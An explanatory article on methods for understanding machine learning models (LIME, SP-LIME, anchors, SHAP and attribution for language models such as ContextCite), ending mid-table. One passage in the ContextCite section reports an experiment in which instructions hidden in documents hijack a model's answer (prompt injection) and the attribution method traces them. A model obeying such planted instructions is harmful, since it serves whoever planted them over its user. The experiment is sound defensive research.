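# Understanding the behaviour of machine learning models: methods from AI research and software engineering

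## Why AI researchers and software engineers both want to understand trained models

A machine learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Email providers use such models to filter spam, banks to score loan applications, and hospitals to look for tumours in scans. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. These numbers encode the rules the trained model uses to make decisions, but in most modern models nobody can read the rules from the numbers.

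Two research communities try to find out why trained models behave as they do. AI researchers mostly produce explanations, which state in terms a person can follow what a model's output depended on. LIME, the best-known explanation method, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Software engineers mostly test models and build simplified descriptions of their behaviour. DeepStellar, a representative example, describes a recurrent neural network (a network that reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time) as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

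### A written rule and a learned one

To block spam, a programmer at an email provider could write a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if its subject line contains "you have won" and its sender is not in the recipient's address book. Anyone who reads this rule can predict which messages it will catch. A tester can check the code by sending a message that meets both conditions. If the message lands in the inbox, the code has a bug in some line that a programmer can find.

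The provider could instead collect a hundred thousand messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and train a classifier on them. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as a search for the parameter values that minimise a loss function, such as the number of misclassified examples. The trained classifier takes in a message and returns the probability that it is spam. The filter then discards any message whose probability exceeds a threshold, which Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes as a common arrangement. A programmer wrote the learning program and picked the threshold, but nobody wrote the rule that separates spam from ordinary mail. In a large network, that rule may combine millions of features in nonlinear ways, and Weld and Bansal note that a person could not work through it by hand.

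The learned filter also lacks a full specification. The written rule defines what should happen to every possible message, so a tester can compare the program's output with it. Testers call such a source of right answers a test oracle. Machine learning systems have no defined expected values, according to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022). Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that this is because people build these systems to answer questions whose answers they do not already have. Companies can pay people to label more messages, but each label gives the right answer for only one message.

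What developers do have is held-out accuracy. They set aside part of the labelled data, train on the remainder, and count the correct answers on the part they set aside. For a model *h* and *m* held-out inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, the score is the share of inputs on which the model's output and the label agree:

$$\text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } h(x_i) = y_i}{m}.$$

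Developers use this number to estimate the probability that the model will be right on future inputs, which they cannot observe directly. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the held-out data resemble those inputs. For example, spammers reword their messages once a filter starts blocking them, so the mail the filter receives drifts away from the mail it was trained on. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, and high held-out accuracy gives little assurance that the model will be right on it.

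### What AI researchers want from an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, distinguishes trust in a prediction from trust in a model. When software predicts that a patient has flu, the doctor must decide whether to trust that prediction. If an explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against, the doctor can check that list against medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction. A hospital deciding whether to install the software must judge how the model will behave on future patients.

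Ribeiro and colleagues' own example shows how held-out accuracy can mislead on that wider decision. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. Explanations of individual predictions pointed to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and carried the same headers, so relying on these words raised the test score. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject, it scored 57.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the held-out posts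 (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. This is a single dataset with a conspicuous flaw, so it shows that held-out accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does.

Researchers call a feature like "Posting" a spurious cue because it accompanies the right answer in the collected data but not in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Some cues are harder to recognise as faults because the pattern behind them is real. Weld and Bansal describe a model, built by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia and treated a history of asthma as lowering it. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because doctors gave them quick and aggressive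 treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have underestimated the risk to asthma patients, whose survival depended on that care. The researchers noticed the problem because they had chosen a type of model that displays each feature's contribution as a graph. A domain expert could correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero.

Researchers also study trained models to learn about the subject of the data, rather than to catch errors. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the field as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships contained in data. A neuroscientist might train a model to predict how cells in the visual system respond to images, with no plan to deploy it, and study the model to learn about the cells. Lipton cautions that supervised models learn associations,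 which may result from an unobserved common cause, so studying a model gives a scientist hypotheses to test.

### What software engineers want from a test

Zhang and colleagues define a machine learning bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. Without a full specification of what the model should do, engineers have to find these mismatches indirectly. One way is to run several spam filters on the same messages and inspect the disagreements, but this requires several runs and misses any error that all the filters share. Another is to specify how two outputs should relate without knowing what either should be. For example, adding a blank line to a spam message should not make the filter classify it as legitimate.

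Robustness testing applies the same idea to very small changes. Zhang and colleagues call a model locally robust at an input *x* if its answer stays the same for every altered input *x′* within a distance δ:

$$\forall x' : \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x').$$

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see.

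Engineers and machine learning specialists do not always agree that a wrong answer is a bug. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug. They have a point, since a filter with 99% accuracy misfiles one message in a hundred while working as designed. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) nevertheless counts malfunctions of the learned function on unseen data as a new type of bug. A developer needs to know whether a misfiled message is a stray error or one of thousands with a common cause, and cannot tell from the output alone.

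Developers also need to understand a trained model to debug it. A fault can lie in the data, in the learning program or in the framework, the library on which the learning program runs. If a spam filter keeps discarding invoices, the cause might be mislabelled invoices in the training set or a defect in the code that reads attachments. In an ordinary program, a developer can follow the execution to the line that went wrong, but a neural network runs much the same arithmetic for every message, so the developer has to examine the values passing through it. Developers usually examine the hidden state, the vector of internal values that a network holds while it processes an input. *DeepCruiser* (2018) grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks into a manageable number of abstract states and used them to steer automatic testing towards defects.

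Maintenance adds to the work, because retraining on new data can change a model's behaviour anywhere. After fixing the problem with invoices, the developer has to check that the filter still catches what it caught before. Engineers also have to give managers and customers some evidence of quality, and a list of passed tests means little without a measure of how much behaviour the tests exercised. For ordinary code, testers can report the share of lines that ran. In a 2019 comparison of traditional and machine learning testing, Zhang and colleagues listed the equivalent measure for machine learning as "unknown".

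The lack of a specification is an even bigger problem for language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. A request for a summary, for example, has many acceptable answers and no label to compare them with. Developers increasingly use another language model to judge the answers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews studies that use language models to decide whether software behaves correctly, and finds that just over half do so without a specification. The basis for a judgement made this way is whatever the judging model learned in training, which somebody would then have to examine too.

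### A shared task with different measures of success

In *LUNA*, a paper on analysing language models through simplified state models, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) call understanding the behaviour of machine learning models "one of the essential tasks in both AI and SE [software engineering] communities". They cite the papers on LIME and DeepStellar, among others, and say that researchers and practitioners want to know the limits of what a model can do so that they can put it to practical use more confidently. The claim comes from a background section and no survey supports it, but the example of the newsgroup classifier is consistent with it. An AI researcher and an engineer would both keep that classifier out of a product, but the researcher would want to know which words drove its predictions, while the engineer would want to know that it fails on new pages because of a fault in the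 training data.

The two lines of work overlapped less than one might expect from their shared aim, at least up to 2019. Zhang and colleagues list interpretability among the properties that engineers might test. Of the 144 papers they survey, 93 focus on correctness and robustness, and only a few test interpretability, privacy or efficiency.

Part of the reason is that the two communities judge success differently. For AI researchers, an explanation succeeds if it matches what the model does and a person can follow it, even if it reveals no fault. Software engineers count a test as successful when it exposes a fault, even if nobody yet knows the cause. Many engineering methods produce a detector, a program that flags cases in which the model has probably gone wrong. Detectors are easy to score, usually by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly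 chosen good one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

Explanation research has no such agreed score. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who work in the field, write that interpretability "lacks clear signals of success". They propose judging it by the decisions it enables outside interpretability research, such as repairing the model or changing how people deploy it. They also ask researchers to carry out the proposed action and measure its effect. They defend exploratory work that leads to no immediate action, but their standard would still bring AI researchers closer to the engineers' habit of asking how a finding can be used.

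Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box methods such as LIME use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods such as DeepStellar also use its internal values or weights. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for the black-box approach because it lets a developer compare two quite different models through the same kind of explanation, or replace one without retraining its users. They concede that some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations, which a black-box approximation cannot supply. White-box methods are limited in practice because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, many of the most powerful models are proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect their weights.

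### Software engineers as users of models

Software engineers now also use models to complete code, predict which files contain defects and review proposed changes, and they have to decide whether to follow the models' advice. *Explainable AI for SE* (Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues, 2023) lists the questions that come up: why has the tool generated this code, and why does it predict that this file is defective? It argues that unexplained predictions lead to distrust, which hinders adoption.

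Recent figures fit only the first half of that argument. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers in which use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 84% used or planned to use such tools, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code dropped from 43% to 33%. Developers evidently adopt tools they do not trust, which makes it more important that they can tell good advice from bad.

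It is less clear whether explanations help them do so. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with a language model's verdict to accept or reject them. Some verdicts came alone, some with review comments, and some with comments plus short explanations attached to the relevant code. Trust was highest with the explanations, at 3.99 out of 5, while agreement with the model peaked at 89.22% with comments only. Both were lowest with the verdict alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may have led people to question the model more. They did not measure whether explanations helped participants catch wrong advice. The researchers generated the explanations by prompting the language model to explain its own review, so the explanations may not reflect how it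 produced that review.

### What "interpretable" can mean

We can't tell from a trust score of 3.99 what the participants meant by trust, and Lipton's objection starts with this ambiguity. He argues that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas, and that authors who call a model interpretable seldom say which one they mean. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it and an explanation adds nothing. If trust means feeling at ease with a model, an explanation could increase it without serving any other purpose. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will serve people's real goals where these differ from the score it was trained to optimize. For example, a police force could trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in the arrest data.

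Lipton finds other aims in the literature besides trust. Scientists hope for clues about causes, and developers want models that still work when conditions change. Some users want more information than a prediction alone gives; a diagnostic tool, for example, might show similar past cases. Others want assurance that decisions are fair. A method that serves one of these aims may not help with the others.

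He also separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. A model can be transparent in the sense that a person could step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties. A linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to step through than a compact neural network, although linear models are commonly said to be interpretable and neural networks are not. People are no more transparent than neural networks in any of these senses. Their explanations of their decisions are post hoc and may come from a different process than the decisions did.

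Lipton's objection does not make the demand for understanding idle. He traces it to a real mismatch between what a test score measures and what a mistake costs in use. It does mean that a claim to have explained a model needs a stated purpose and a way of checking it. Murdoch and colleagues offer three criteria for that:

- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Held-out accuracy is the usual measure, though they want it to be stable and to hold up for each class as well as on average.
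- **Descriptive accuracy** is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Other authors call this faithfulness or fidelity.
- **Relevancy** is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

Accurate prediction and accurate description of a model often conflict. A short list of spam rules is an exact description of how the filter works but may miss much of the spam, while a large network may catch more and be harder to describe. Post hoc methods describe the network without changing its predictions, at the risk of describing it wrongly.

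How much each criterion matters depends on the purpose. The explanations that exposed the newsgroup classifier's flaw were useful to a developer because they described a bad model correctly. A scholar studying how Christians and atheists write would have learned nothing from them, since the model had learned about message headers. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when someone audits a model for fairness. Descriptive accuracy is also much harder to measure. Predictions can be checked against the labels in held-out data, but nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a complex model's outputs, so people who explain models also lack a test oracle.

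## LIME: explaining one prediction with a simple model fitted around it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It alters the input in many random ways, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This surrogate model imitates the complex one and is small enough for a person to read. A classifier's full decision rule may be too complicated to summarize briefly, but close to one input it may be nearly linear, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it matches how the model behaves near the input. Local faithfulness does not make an explanation accurate for the whole model, since a word that determines how one review is classified may be irrelevant to most others.

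### The algorithm

LIME begins by describing the input in parts that a person can recognise. Many text classifiers convert words into embeddings, lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME describes a text by the words it contains, whatever the classifier uses internally. For an image, the parts are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Let *x* be the input as the model receives it, and let *x′* be its interpretable version, a list of ones and zeros in which 1 means that a part is present and 0 that it is absent. The procedure then runs as follows:

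1. LIME removes a random selection of the parts that are present in *x′*. It draws the number of parts to keep at random, and then draws which ones. The result is another list of ones and zeros, *z′*.
2. It turns *z′* back into an input *z* that the model can process, by leaving out the missing words or greying out the missing patches.
3. It runs the model on *z* and records the output *f*(*z*), such as the probability that a review is positive.
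4. It gives the sample a weight π<sub>x</sub>(*z*), which is larger the closer *z* is to *x*.
5. After *N* samples, it fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, using at most *K* parts of the input.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here ξ(*x*) is the explanation, *f* is the model, and *G* is the family of surrogates to choose from. The term 𝓛 measures how badly a surrogate *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) measures how complex *g* is. The arg min picks the surrogate with the lowest total. For a linear surrogate, *g*(*z′*) = *w<sub>g</sub>* · *z′*, which adds up the weights *w<sub>g</sub>* of the parts that are present. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the set 𝒵 of samples:

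$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The function π<sub>x</sub> is an exponential kernel. For the distance *D*, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The kernel equals 1 for the original input and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. If σ is small, only lightly altered inputs affect the fit. Increasing σ gives the other samples more weight, until all samples count almost equally.

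The complexity term Ω(*g*) is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* parts and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would mean trying a huge number of combinations, so LIME approximates the search with a method called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which forces many of them to zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until *K* parts have nonzero weights. Because the penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, LIME then removes the penalty and refits the *K* parts by weighted least squares. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the current software instead uses ridge regression by default, which keeps a mild penalty on large weights.

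The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on how long the model takes to run and how many samples LIME draws, not on the size of the training set. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier. Inception had labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which the two instruments share, so the mistake was reasonable.

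Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways LIME can fail. First, the parts into which the input is divided may not capture what the model responds to. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Second, the model may be strongly nonlinear even close to the input, so no linear surrogate will be faithful. Measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples can reveal some of these failures, and a developer can show that score alongside the explanation.

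### A worked example: "not bad film"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "not bad film" a positive score of 0.8. Removing "not" lowers the score to 0.1, removing "bad" lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. The word "film" has no effect, so the eight subsets of the three words produce only four different scores. The table compares those scores with two linear surrogates, each with a constant term. The first fits only the full review and the three versions with one word missing, while the second fits all eight subsets with equal weight.

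| Words kept, with or without "film" | Classifier | Surrogate fitted to single removals | Surrogate fitted to all eight subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| neither | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Removing "not" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, and removing "bad" lowers it to 0.4. The surrogate fitted to these single removals therefore gives "not" a weight of 0.7 and "bad" a weight of 0.4, and it reproduces these scores exactly. But when both words are removed, it subtracts both weights and predicts −0.3, which is not a possible probability.

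In the surrogate fitted to all eight subsets, a word's weight is the average score of the subsets containing it minus the average score of those without it. Subsets with "not" average 0.6 and those without it average 0.3, so "not" has a weight of 0.3. Subsets with and without "bad" both average 0.45, so "bad" has a weight of 0. The surrogate's score is wrong for every subset, but never by more than 0.2. It gives the full review 0.6 instead of 0.8.

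The kernel width determines where LIME's explanation falls between these two. A very narrow kernel gives weights close to 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", and a very wide one gives weights close to 0.3 and 0. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that the default for text is equivalent to a bandwidth of 0.25 with cosine distance. At that setting, a version of this review with one word missing counts 0.76 times as much as the full review, one with two words missing counts 0.24 times as much, and the empty review counts almost nothing. If each subset enters the fit once, the weights are about 0.52 for "not" and 0.22 for "bad". Changing the width therefore changes how much "bad" appears to matter, even though the classifier is the same. None of these answers is wrong, since each describes a neighbourhood of a different size, but the weights alone don't show which size was used.

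No choice of width lets a linear surrogate express what this classifier does. Let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the same for "bad". The classifier's score is then exactly

$$f = 0.5 - 0.1\,n - 0.4\,b + 0.8\,nb.$$

Each word lowers the score on its own, but together they raise it through the product term 0.8*nb*. A linear surrogate has no product terms, so with a narrow kernel it has to spread the effect of the combination over the two words. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar result when explaining a neural network's positive prediction for the sentence "This is not bad." LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination was responsible. A reader who assumed from its weight that "bad" raises the score by itself would expect "bad film" to score well, but it scores 0.1 in the worked example.

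Other surrogates can represent combinations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists versions that replace the linear model with decision trees, random forests or logical rules. LIME's inventors proposed if-then rules, which they call anchors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain in *Nothing Else Matters* that a reader of a linear explanation cannot easily tell which other inputs it applies to. An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies. In the worked example, the anchor would be "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', predict positive".

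To find an anchor, the algorithm searches for the shortest rule with high precision. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that receive the same prediction as the original. The algorithm builds the rule one condition at a time, each time adding the condition that raises precision most. In a test on census and hospital data, anchors were more precise than linear explanations at every level of coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured rules, since two anchors were enough to describe the model's behaviour on 65% of one dataset and 81% of the other. They also used anchors to explain a system that answers questions about pictures, and found that for one image, questions containing "What" would get the answer "banana" about 95% of the time.

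### SP-LIME: a few explanations to represent the whole model

A developer deciding whether to release a classifier needs to know how it handles more than one review, but does not have time to read thousands of explanations. SP-LIME ("submodular pick" LIME) lets the developer set *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and then picks *B* inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features.

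It starts by running LIME on all *n* inputs in a collection and putting the results in a table *W*, with one row for each input and one column for each word. The entry *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the absolute weight of word *j* in the explanation of input *i*. Each word receives an overall importance *I<sub>j</sub>*, which is higher if the word helps to explain many inputs. The coverage *c* of a set *V* of inputs is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

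$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j.$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each word counts once however often it appears. Suppose the explanations of two book reviews contain only "excellent" and "plot", and the explanation of a third contains only "refund". Once SP-LIME has picked one of the first two reviews, the other adds nothing to the coverage, so the third is the better choice.

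Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. SP-LIME therefore builds the set greedily, adding at each step the input that raises coverage most. The resulting coverage is always at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible. This guarantee depends on submodularity, which here means that an explanation adds no more coverage to a set than it would to any part of that set. At any step, adding all *B* inputs from the best possible set would close the gap between current and best coverage, so at least one of them alone would close at least 1/*B* of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After *B* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)<sup>*B*</sup> of the original, which is less than 1/*e*.

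This guarantee covers only the selection of explanations. If LIME's explanations are wrong, the ones SP-LIME selects will be wrong too. SP-LIME also needs features that recur across inputs. The word "refund" can appear in many reviews, but a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models for which they knew the right answer. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews to build decision trees and logistic regression models that relied on at most ten words for any one review. They then counted how many of those words appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average for both types of model and both datasets. A simpler method, which removes one influential word after another until the prediction changes,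 did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The result shows that LIME can find the right words when a model uses only a few, but not that the weights were right or that LIME would do as well on the complex models for which people need it.

A simulation then tested whether explanations could help someone choose the better of two models. The researchers added ten artificial words that were associated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the model that relied on such words in fewer predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better model more often with SP-LIME than with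 any other method. SP-LIME's advantage over randomly chosen explanations was greatest when the user saw only a few.

The experiments with people compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers with the cleaned version, which had a lower test score but did better on new web pages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and judged which would do better in the real world. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six documents with six highlighted words per explanation, and 100 people took part in each condition. Most workers picked the cleaned classifier with every method, and they did so most often when they saw LIME explanations of documents that SP-LIME had selected.

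Other workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, producing 50, and five more worked on each of the 50, producing 250. The three rounds took an average of 3.6 minutes each. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. When SP-LIME chose the documents, each sequence of three workers removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them. When the documents were chosen randomly, they removed 157 words and the classifier improved less.

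In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of huskies and wolves in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 10 of its predictions, including one husky labelled as a wolf and one wolf labelled as a husky, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

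That is a large change, but the study had no control group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time. The faults were also easy to show, snow with image patches and the newsgroup headers with single words. These experiments show that LIME can expose a conspicuous fault to people who are looking for one. Later researchers examined how stable its explanations are and how much they help in cases that suit the method less well.

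### SHAP: different sample weights, with a reason behind them

LIME leaves the kernel to the developer's judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived one from three conditions that they thought an explanation should meet. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), still produces a constant plus one weight φ<sub>*i*</sub> for each part of the input. It requires the following:

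- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the weights of all parts in the input add up to the model's actual output for that input.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the input has a weight of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a part contributes more, or just as much, whatever other parts are present, the weight of that part does not fall.

Only one set of weights satisfies all three. It consists of the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. For an input with *M* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

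$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr],$$

where *F* is the set of all parts, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out part *i*, |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and *f<sub>x</sub>*(*S*) is the model's output when only the parts in *S* are present. Each bracket is the change in the output when part *i* joins a subset. The factor in front makes the sum equal to the average change over every possible order in which the parts could arrive.

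In the review "not bad film", the word "film" doesn't affect the score, so only the order of the other two words matters. Adding "not" first changes the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it after "bad" changes the score from 0.1 to 0.8. These changes, −0.1 and 0.7, average 0.3. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and 0.4, which average 0. The constant is 0.5, the score with no words, and 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 gives 0.8, the score of the full review. The equal fit to all eight subsets had the same weights, but its constant was 0.3, so it gave the review a score of 0.6, which violates local accuracy. The weights agree here because the only interaction is between two words, but they can differ when three or more words interact.

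Computing the average directly is slow, because the number of subsets doubles with every part. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields the same values if it has no complexity penalty and weights each sample by

$$\pi_{x'}(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)},$$

where |*z′*| is the number of parts present. They call this version Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all parts or no parts are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. Among the remaining samples, those with almost everything and those with almost nothing count most. For a text of 15 words, a sample with one word left has the same weight as a sample with one word missing, and each counts 1,716 times as much as a sample with seven words. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives little weight to nearly empty texts, because they are far from the original.

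In tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than an earlier way of estimating Shapley values, and LIME's weights could differ noticeably from the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in simple cases. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. The most common answer among 30 people agreed better with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values match how people share out credit, but it does not show whether a list of weights adequately describes a model. SHAP's surrogate is still linear, and when "not" is removed from the review, it predicts a score of 0.5, while the classifier gives 0.1.

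SHAP also defines a feature's absence differently. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so *f<sub>x</sub>*(*S*) stands for the model's expected output when only the values in *S* are known. If a bank wants to know what the model would predict without an applicant's income, it averages the predictions over the incomes the applicant might have. Ideally, these incomes would be typical of people who share the applicant's other details. But Kernel SHAP usually treats features as independent and draws values from the whole dataset, so the average may include implausible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

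### Local attribution for language models

According to *TRUE* (2026), removing parts of the input and watching the output is still among the most widely used ways to explain a model without looking inside it. For language models, researchers remove or replace tokens (words or pieces of words), longer segments of the supplied text, or whole prompts. LIME and SHAP have to be adapted for these models, which return text instead of a single score, so researchers must choose a number to explain. A prompt may also contain thousands of tokens, and each altered version requires another run of a large model.

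*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses LIME's method with both changes to find which sentences of a supplied document led a model to make a particular statement. It creates shortened versions of the document by deleting each sentence with probability one half. For each version, it computes the probability *p* that the model would give its original response, without generating a new one. It then converts *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which suits linear regression better because it has no upper or lower limit. Lasso fits a linear surrogate to these values, and the weight of each sentence is its score. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only two sentences made much difference.

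ContextCite has no distance kernel, so it corresponds to the fit on all eight subsets of "not bad film". The common alternative, leave-one-out attribution, removes one sentence at a time and corresponds to the fit on single removals. The difference matters when a document states the same fact twice. Removing either sentence changes little, because the model can still use the other, so leave-one-out scores both near zero. ContextCite's random deletions sometimes remove both sentences, so both receive credit.

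Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. Deleting the sentences ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the response at least as much as deleting those chosen by the other methods they tried, including leave-one-out. When they hid instructions in the documents to hijack the model's answer (prompt injection), ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. ContextCite identifies the sentences that caused a statement, which may not support it. If the model has misread a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence even though it does not back up the claim.

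Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of runs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that group tokens into phrases, sentences or paragraphs, and proposes choosing each new alteration based on the responses so far. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, for example by using a smaller model to discard sources that are unlikely to matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns a linear surrogate from the model's attention weights. These are internal numbers that control how strongly each token draws on others, so the method needs white-box access.

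The choice of which number to explain also causes problems. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests a version of LIME that measures the probability of the original answer, and warns that paraphrases distort its results. If the model gives the same answer in different words after a sentence is removed, the probability of the original wording drops sharply, and the sentence looks important when it was not. Companies that offer only a chat window also do not reveal these probabilities. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, a Shapley method that compares the responses themselves. If removing "sort" from a programmer's prompt stops the model from suggesting sorting operations, "sort" receives a high score. TokenSHAP samples combinations of tokens at random because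 testing all of them is infeasible. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley-type methods are much better suited to tables of data than to open-ended text.

Every one of these methods also depends on what it means to remove something. Three definitions are in use, and each gives the model a different text when "not" disappears from "not bad film":

| Definition of removal | What the model receives |
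|---|---|
| Deletion | "bad film" |
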